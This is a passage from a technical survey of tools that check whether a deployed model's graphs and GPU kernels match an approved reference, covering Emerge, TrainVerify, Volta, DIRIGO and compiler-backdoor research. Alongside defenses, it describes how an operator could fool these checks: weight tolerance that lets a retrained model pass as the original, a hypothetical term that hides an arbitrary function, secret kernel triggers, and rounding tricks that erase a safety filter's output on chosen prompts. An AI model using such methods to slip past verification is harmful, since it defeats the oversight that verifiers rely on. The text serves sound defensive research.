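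If two different layers had the same fingerprint, Scalify would skip the second one, so a verifier should compute fingerprints with a cryptographic hash.

### Entangle, Aerify and TrainVerify

*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Entangle, which also uses e-graphs. It checks whether the reference model's outputs can be rebuilt from the distributed model's outputs just by rearranging and adding them, so the two sets of outputs need not be equal. If so, Entangle returns the formula.

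An equivalence check can detect a bug like one from ByteDance, in a program that had to compute XA with X divided by rows and the expert weights A divided among the devices. One device computed X₁A₁ and the other computed X₂A₂, but neither computed X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. Every tensor had the expected shape, but no rearrangement can recover the missing products.

Entangle took between 10 and 245 seconds to check models such as GPT and Llama-3. It works through the reference graph one operation at a time, so both graphs must have had the same optimizations. If only one graph uses a fused kernel, Entangle may report a bug that does not exist, though Wang and colleagues saw no false alarms in their tests. They mention a similar tool, Aerify, which is meant to cover optimizations as well as the division of work. Aerify requires equal outputs, and its code was not available to them for comparison.

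*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) turns both graphs into formulas over the real numbers. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, to look for an input on which the graphs produce different outputs. If no such input exists, the graphs are equivalent. The proof covers a full training step, including the gradients, whereas Zulkifli and colleagues tested Scalify only on inference graphs.

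The formulas would be enormous at full size, so Lu and colleagues also split the model into stages and shrink the tensors. Every element of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a small matrix can stand in for a large one if its inner dimension is at least two, so that the sum still contains an addition. They prove that a result for the small tensors also holds for the full-size ones, provided that each operation applies one formula in a regular pattern. A verifier would have to exclude operations that, for example, treat the thousandth row differently.

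On a 32-core machine with 1.34 TB of memory, TrainVerify took 8 hours to check a plan for training Llama3-405B on 8,192 GPUs. Zulkifli and colleagues say it takes days for this model, but even 8 hours is far longer than Scalify needs. TrainVerify detected all 14 faulty plans that Lu and colleagues recreated.

TrainVerify also lets the user replace an approximate step with the exact one before checking. This allows training programs to pass when they approximate the reference on purpose, for example by averaging over one device instead of all of them. A verifier should forbid this option, because a dishonest operator could use it to hide any step.

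### How Emerge compares two implementations

A server often runs a rewritten model instead of a divided copy of the reference. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains widely used reference implementations, and vLLM has faster versions of many of the same models, with different operations and fused kernels. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia, Hu et al., 2026) describes Emerge, which compares the two. Emerge captures both graphs with TorchDynamo, the first component of torch.compile, and works out most of the rewrite rules itself.

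Part of GPT-2 shows how this works. To multiply an input a by a weight matrix and add a bias b, Transformers uses an operation called `addmm` and vLLM uses `linear`:

addmm(b, a, c) = b + ac

linear(a, w, b) = awᵀ + b

Here wᵀ is the transpose of w. The two libraries store the weights in opposite layouts, so w = cᵀ. Substituting this gives a(cᵀ)ᵀ + b = ac + b, and the results are equal. Emerge has to discover this without being told:

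1. It runs both models on the same input and attaches the resulting tensor to every node.
2. It matches the models' inputs and weights by value. When two weight tensors do not match directly, it tries transposing, reshaping, splitting and joining them, and so finds that w = cᵀ.
3. It merges whatever follows by congruence. In this example, that includes the embedding and the first normalization.
4. It looks for nodes that are in different classes but have the same values, within a tolerance of 10⁻² by default. The outputs of `addmm` and `linear` are such a pair.
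5. It traces both nodes back to inputs that they share and replaces those inputs with variables. This produces the rule linear(a, transpose(c), b) ↔ addmm(b, a, c).
6. It validates the rule, merges the two nodes and updates the rest of the e-graph.

Emerge prioritizes the most general rule. In GPT-2, the input a comes from a normalization layer, but the rule does not require this, so Emerge can reuse the rule elsewhere.

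Emerge's validation method depends on the operations in the rule. If the rule contains only simple arithmetic or rearranges tensors, Emerge tries to prove it with an SMT solver. The solver can prove a rule with a condition attached, such as that `split` with pieces of 512 does the same as `chunk` with three pieces when the dimension has length 1,536. If the rule includes a fused kernel or a more complicated operation such as `linear`, Emerge runs both sides on random inputs and compares the results. Compilers that search for faster graphs use similar methods. According to Wang and colleagues, TASO and TensorRight check their rewrites with solvers, while PET and Mirage evaluate both versions on different inputs.

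### What Emerge found and missed

Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on a server with 2 TB of memory and an NVIDIA A800 GPU. Emerge established equivalence for models from five families, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They have not tried it on models with 200 billion parameters or more, and the number of pairs to compare can grow with the square of the graph's size.

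Across the five models, Emerge used 86 rules, or 54 after removing duplicates. The solver proved 64 of the 86, and the other 22 passed only random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule lead to a wrong result, but they acknowledge that one could.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and identified the exact faulty operation in six cases. TTrace, which compares intermediate tensors from two runs and allows for rounding, detected seven. Emerge also found eight new issues, all of which developers confirmed. Three of them involved a setting for how GPT-2 and related models scale attention, which some versions of the attention code ignored without warning.

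One of the three missed bugs involved how the program loaded the weights, which happens outside the captured graph. The other two affected only code that the test inputs did not reach, such as a branch for long prompts. Models with many experts pose a similar problem, because each input activates only some of them.

### Using the checkers for attestation

A verifier could run these tools on its own machine before deployment and add the hash of each graph that passes to the allowlist, so the server would still need only an exact match. The operator in the earlier example needed 24 graphs. Reviewers might have to examine only three of them, one for each number format, and the checker could then compare the rest with those three.

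But the developers designed these tools to find honest mistakes, such as a forgotten all-reduce. An operator who wants to deceive the verifier can study the tools and design a graph that passes.

Emerge's tolerance would help such an operator. Emerge matches weights by value and merges them without further proof. Weights in language models are often only a few hundredths in size, so if Emerge allows an absolute difference of 0.01, a weight of 0.02 could become 0.029 and still match. Fine-tuning often changes weights by less than 0.01, so a model retrained to answer dangerous requests might pass as the original. The verifier can prevent this by hashing the weights. If the two libraries store them differently, the verifier can transpose them first, which involves no rounding.

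Tolerance is also dangerous inside the graph, because small differences can add up while an e-graph treats them as zero. Suppose the reference computes y = hW, and the operator's graph computes this instead:

y′ = hW + 0.005 · g(h)

Here g is any function with values between −1 and 1. Since y and y′ never differ by more than 0.005, Emerge would propose a rule that they are equal. The rule includes a matrix multiplication, so Emerge would validate it by random tests, and the rule would pass if the tests allowed the same error. Later in the graph, the operator adds 200 · (y′ − hW) to the model's output. This term equals g(h), which can be as large as 1. But the e-graph would now have y′ and hW in the same class, so Emerge would treat the term as 200 · (hW − hW), or zero, and accept the graph. The attack is hypothetical, but it uses only steps that Emerge is designed to take.

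Random testing also rarely finds behavior that depends on a secret trigger. A kernel could work normally unless its input contains one particular 64-bit pattern. If each test tries one random pattern, a million tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it. Emerge missed the two long-prompt bugs for a similar reason, although their triggers were accidental.

Fused kernels, such as vLLM's attention operation, are the natural place to hide a trigger. Emerge can test the verifier's copy of a kernel, but the server may run a different kernel under the same name.

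A solver's proof that two graphs are equivalent may not hold on real hardware if it assumes exact arithmetic. Over the real numbers, (x + t) − t always equals x. In 32-bit arithmetic, if t is 10²⁰ and x is of ordinary size, the sum rounds to t and the result is 0. A model's operator could make t zero for most prompts and huge for a few chosen ones, erasing a safety filter's output only on those few. TrainVerify and Emerge's solver both treat values as real numbers, and Lu and colleagues explicitly leave rounding out of scope.

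### Fixed rules and approved kernels

A verifier can close most of these gaps by deciding in advance what it will accept:

- It uses a fixed set of rules, each of which a solver has proved or experts have reviewed. The operator cannot add any. Otherwise they could add relu(x) ↔ x and delete every ReLU in the model.
- It excludes rules that are true only in exact arithmetic and can go badly wrong with rounding, such as (x + t) − t ↔ x.
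- It allows no tolerance when matching weights or merging classes.
- It accepts a fused kernel only if the compiled binary is on an allowlist and a reviewed rule describes what the kernel computes.
- It treats a failed proof as a rejection, even if the operator says that the checker merely lacks a rule.

Writing the rules takes little work. Scalify's rules and support for the compiler's operations take about 6,500 lines of code, and adding sequence parallelism, another way of dividing a model, took two rules and 30 lines. In Entangle, each additional rule for a custom kernel took fewer than 40 lines. Lu and colleagues spent 32 hours rewriting 40 operations for TrainVerify's solver. A government or a large company could easily pay for this work, and the results could be used for many models.

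The larger drawback is that the verifier loses Emerge's main advantage, handling unfamiliar implementations without anyone writing rules for them. Probably none of the five models would have passed without the rules that had been checked only by random tests, because vLLM uses a fused attention kernel for all of them. Somebody would have to review that kernel, and review it again whenever vLLM's developers changed it. Until each review was finished, an honest operator would have to keep using the old version or replace the kernel with slower operations that the checker supports.

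## Whether the compiled kernels compute what the graph says

After a verifier approves a graph, a compiler still has to turn it into kernels. The compiler can make mistakes, and even a correct compilation usually changes the rounding. The verifier has to decide which differences matter before it can judge whether a kernel matches its graph.

### Three definitions of equivalence

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines three standards for models that sort inputs into classes. M(x) is the original model's list of scores for an input x, one per class, and C(x) is the compiled model's list. The function argmax picks the class with the highest score.

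| Standard | Requirement | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
| Decision equivalence | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | Every possible input |
| Observable decision equivalence | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | A finite sample, usually random |

Running the two models side by side can establish only observable decision equivalence, because nobody can try every input.

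### A test with 100 inputs

Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers, a small convolutional network, a VGG network and ResNet34, before and after compilation. They used PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime on an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPU, and ran 100 random test images through each combination. In all 18 combinations the scores differed slightly, so the compilers failed the strictest standard, but they met the weakest because every predicted class stayed the same.

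Chen and colleagues report that the largest difference in each combination was between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The low end is surprisingly small for 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighboring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Their table gives logarithms, and if these are natural logarithms, the range is instead about 0.00001 to 0.002.

One of their examples shows where such differences come from. A small model multiplies its input by 0.1, adds 0.3, and then normalizes the result. The compiler fuses the two steps and calculates the new constants in advance:

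((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. With x = 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, the original gives 0.30000000000000004. The fused version gives 0.3 if the compiler calculates the new constant in the same format.

A sample of 100 inputs can rule out only fairly common disagreements. If two versions disagreed on 3% of inputs, they would still agree on all 100 about 5% of the time.

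### Inputs that change the prediction

If compilation changes no score by more than δ, the predicted class can change only when the two highest scores are within 2δ of each other. Chen and colleagues searched for such near-ties in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. For 31 of the models, they found inputs on which PyTorch's unmodified compiler changed the prediction. These models are not decision equivalent to their compiled versions, although most would probably pass an ordinary test.

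An honest user would rarely encounter such an input, because the search produces artificial images close to the model's decision boundary. A deliberate attack is the greater danger. Chen and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally before compilation and differently afterwards, even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. A verifier should therefore run its safety tests on the compiled model, and preferably on the exact binaries that the server will use.

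Chen and colleagues consider two defenses. One is fine-tuning the model before compiling it. In three prepared models, this cut the rate at which the hidden behavior appeared from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%. The rates for clean models were 10%, 10% and 1%, so some of the effect remained. Fine-tuning also left many of the natural inputs that change predictions, and it needs labeled data and GPU time. It also changes the weights and therefore their hash, which is a drawback for a verifier.

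The other defense is to verify the compiler formally. Chen and colleagues point out that existing methods cover a limited set of compiler passes and check for logical errors. Rounding differences are not logical errors, so these methods would accept the fusion above. Chen and colleagues leave verifying rounding to future work.

### When the compiler makes a mistake

Compilers also make errors. *XLA from the Trenches* reports that Google has fixed more than 142 bugs that a new testing system found in its XLA compiler for TPUs, and that 103 more findings are under review. Most of the fixed bugs were silent, meaning the program ran normally but produced wrong numbers. A test suite that runs well over a million tests on each pass had missed them. One such bug reached a customer, whose evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update.

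About 43% of the bugs were in the lowest layer of the compiler, which generates instructions from the optimized graph, so a check on that graph cannot detect them. In one case, a program rounded a 32-bit number to 16 bits, converted it back, and subtracted the result from the original to find the rounding error. For 1.0003, the nearest 16-bit number is 1, so the answer should be 0.0003. The optimized graph contained both conversions, but the generated kernel skipped them and calculated x − x, so all 131,072 results were zero.

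Some bugs appear only with certain tile sizes. Google's autotuner therefore compares the output of each candidate kernel with that of the default configuration. A verifier that accepts every candidate from an approved compiler should require a similar test, because the fastest candidate may be miscompiled.

### Differences between accelerators

The same graph can also give different results on different chips. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 test models by recombining parts of about 4,000 real ones, and ran them with random inputs on five accelerators. They counted two outputs as different if any element differed by more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of its value. The middle column below covers the 87,840 models that ran on every platform without compilation. The last column covers the 77,291 of those whose outputs agreed on every platform.

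| Accelerator | Output differs from NVIDIA H200 | torch.compile fails |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 14.1% | 2.2% |

Compilation also changed the output of about 1.1% of the models on the Apple and Huawei chips. NVIDIA and AMD chips had the fewest such changes, mostly infinities turning into "not a number" values or the reverse. PyTorch's older JIT mode, which optimizes less, was more reliable than torch.compile.

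Many of the differences between chips were much more serious than rounding. Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operators on the Huawei platform and 11 on Apple's. Apple's padding operator, for example, corrupted existing data when the padding was very long. Some Huawei operators silently converted 64-bit numbers to a less precise format than the graph specified.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for popular models, which developers test more carefully than random combinations of operators. But they show that a verifier who approves a graph on one platform cannot assume it will behave the same way on another. Even a correct graph, a non-malicious compiler and agreement on sampled inputs do not together establish that the compiled model behaves identically.

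### Linking a kernel to its graph

A verifier has four ways to connect a kernel with an approved graph:

- **Trusted compiler.** The verifier relies on the output of a measured compiler, including any bugs.
- **Recorded compilation.** The verifier rebuilds the kernel and compares hashes, as in the XLA recipe. This detects tampering, but a compiler bug would produce the same wrong kernel both times.
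- **Proof for each compilation.** A separate program checks that the compiler's output matches its input. Computer scientists call this translation validation. It can catch compiler bugs, and the compiler no longer has to be trustworthy.
- **Kernel equivalence checking.** A program compares the finished kernel with a simple reference version, regardless of who or what wrote the kernel.

Translation validation works best for ordinary CPU code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Trivet, which checks optimizations in LLVM, a compiler framework that Triton uses. A language model writes each proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it. Trivet handles integer instructions, mostly in code without loops, so it cannot yet check a typical machine-learning kernel.

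A GPU system described in *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It replaces most of Triton's compiler with a language model that writes PTX directly from Triton source. Across 22 kernels, its output ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's own. Every kernel must pass random tests, and an equivalence checker can also examine it. But the model used more than 100 kinds of PTX instruction that Triton's compiler had not, and limiting it to instructions that the original checker supported removed the speed advantage. Costa and colleagues extended the checker to NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but have not yet proved the extended version sound.

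### How kernel equivalence checking works

Costa and colleagues extended Volta, which *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta runs both kernels with symbols in place of numbers, so every output element becomes a formula in the inputs. It then checks whether the two kernels' formulas for each element are always equal.

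For example, softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two scores, a simple kernel calculates the first probability as:

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

FlashAttention subtracts the larger score, m, from both to avoid very large numbers:

eᵃ⁻ᵐ / (eᵃ⁻ᵐ + eᵇ⁻ᵐ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by eᵐ gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent. Volta also detects data races, in which two threads use the same memory location in an unpredictable order and at least one of them writes to it. If Volta finds none, a theorem guarantees that every possible order of the threads gives the same formulas.

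Volta took about two minutes to check each optimized matrix-multiplication kernel and under three to check each version of FlashAttention. Driscoll and colleagues also used it to compare optimized kernels from the TileLang compiler with simpler ones from the same compiler, which took 4 to 79 seconds, depending on the tile size. But Volta compares only one block of threads from each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. An operator could exploit that assumption by altering another block.

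### Results on thousands of kernels

Two newer checkers cover whole kernels. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes DIRIGO, which compares a CUDA program directly with the PyTorch operations it replaces. DIRIGO picks one position in the output, works back to the inputs that affect it, and uses a solver to check that position for every possible input before moving on to other positions. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) compares complete kernels or sequences of kernels, and reuses a proof when two output positions follow the same formula.

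Biberstein and colleagues tested AI-written programs that had already passed ordinary tests. Vu and Tan tested kernels from open-source libraries.

| Outcome | DIRIGO (6,988 programs) | RACER (2,408 kernels) |
|---|---|---|
| No difference found | 3,341, including 1,646 proved at every position | 1,698, each proved for at least one configuration |
| Faulty or suspicious | 600 faulty | 197 suspicious |
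| Out of time | 1,175 | 14 |
| Unsupported | 1,872 | 499 |

Vu and Tan traced their results to 82 separate bugs, of which 76 were new. Volta detected only nine of the 82. Vu and Tan estimate that ordinary testing could find 47 even if it tried every possible input, because some bugs cause errors within the test's tolerance or depend on something other than the input. In one library, a kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a small constant. It later recovers v, which equals 1/r² − ε, but adds ε instead of subtracting it, so the result is too large by 2ε. That error can be smaller than the tolerance needed to allow for rounding in correct kernels.

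Biberstein and colleagues found a larger error that tests also missed. A kernel that should have summed a column of numbers left out half of them. For typical inputs, both the correct sum and the wrong one were so negative that the next operation turned both into nearly zero. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the correct and incorrect outputs never differed by more than 0.0005, far below the test's tolerance of 0.01.

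DIRIGO found 97.3% of the faulty programs within two minutes, but complete proofs can take much longer. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that 58% of the programs without a detected bug would need less than an hour, and the slowest about seven years. They recommend checking only some output positions when time is short, because accidental bugs usually affect most of the output. A dishonest operator could alter a single position, such as the score of one token, so a verifier that suspects the operator needs the complete proof.

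### What the proofs leave out

Volta, DIRIGO and RACER all treat floating-point values as exact real numbers, as TrainVerify does, so a proof does not guarantee the same prediction on every input. The result could still change on the inputs that Chen and colleagues found. Real-number arithmetic can even hide a compiler bug. Volta ignores conversions between number formats, so it would calculate zero for both the correct and the faulty version of Google's rounding example.

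*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs with exact tests. The method first delays some of a kernel's memory operations to see whether timing changes its output, which took a median of 88 seconds per kernel. An AI agent then rewrites the kernel and its reference in a simpler form, and each rewritten version must match its original bit for bit in every test. Finally, agents prove that the simplified versions compute the same function over the real numbers. This method handled optimized matrix-multiplication kernels that use features the proof system can't handle directly. But the bit-for-bit match is checked only on the tested inputs, so a kernel with a secret trigger could pass if its simplified version left the trigger out.

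Kernels that calculate memory addresses from their data, such as vLLM's paged attention, are as difficult for these checkers as for Honeycomb. Volta and RACER reject them, and DIRIGO assumes a program contains none, so a verifier would probably have to review them by hand. Each proof also applies only to fixed tensor sizes, so a server that accepts several sizes needs a proof for each.

The three symbolic checkers analyze PTX, not the native instructions that the GPU runs, so the verifier still has to trust NVIDIA's assembler, or the driver if it does the final translation. The verifier can compile the approved PTX once, add the hash of the resulting binary to the allowlist, and refuse to let the driver generate a new one.

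A verifier could do all of this before deployment and record which operation each approved binary performs. The earlier example had 40 kernels with 3,000 possible configurations each. At two minutes per proof, checking all 120,000 would take about 4,000 hours on a single processor core, or under two days on a 128-core machine with enough memory. The server would then only have to compare hashes and confirm that each kernel runs at the right place in the graph and with the right data.
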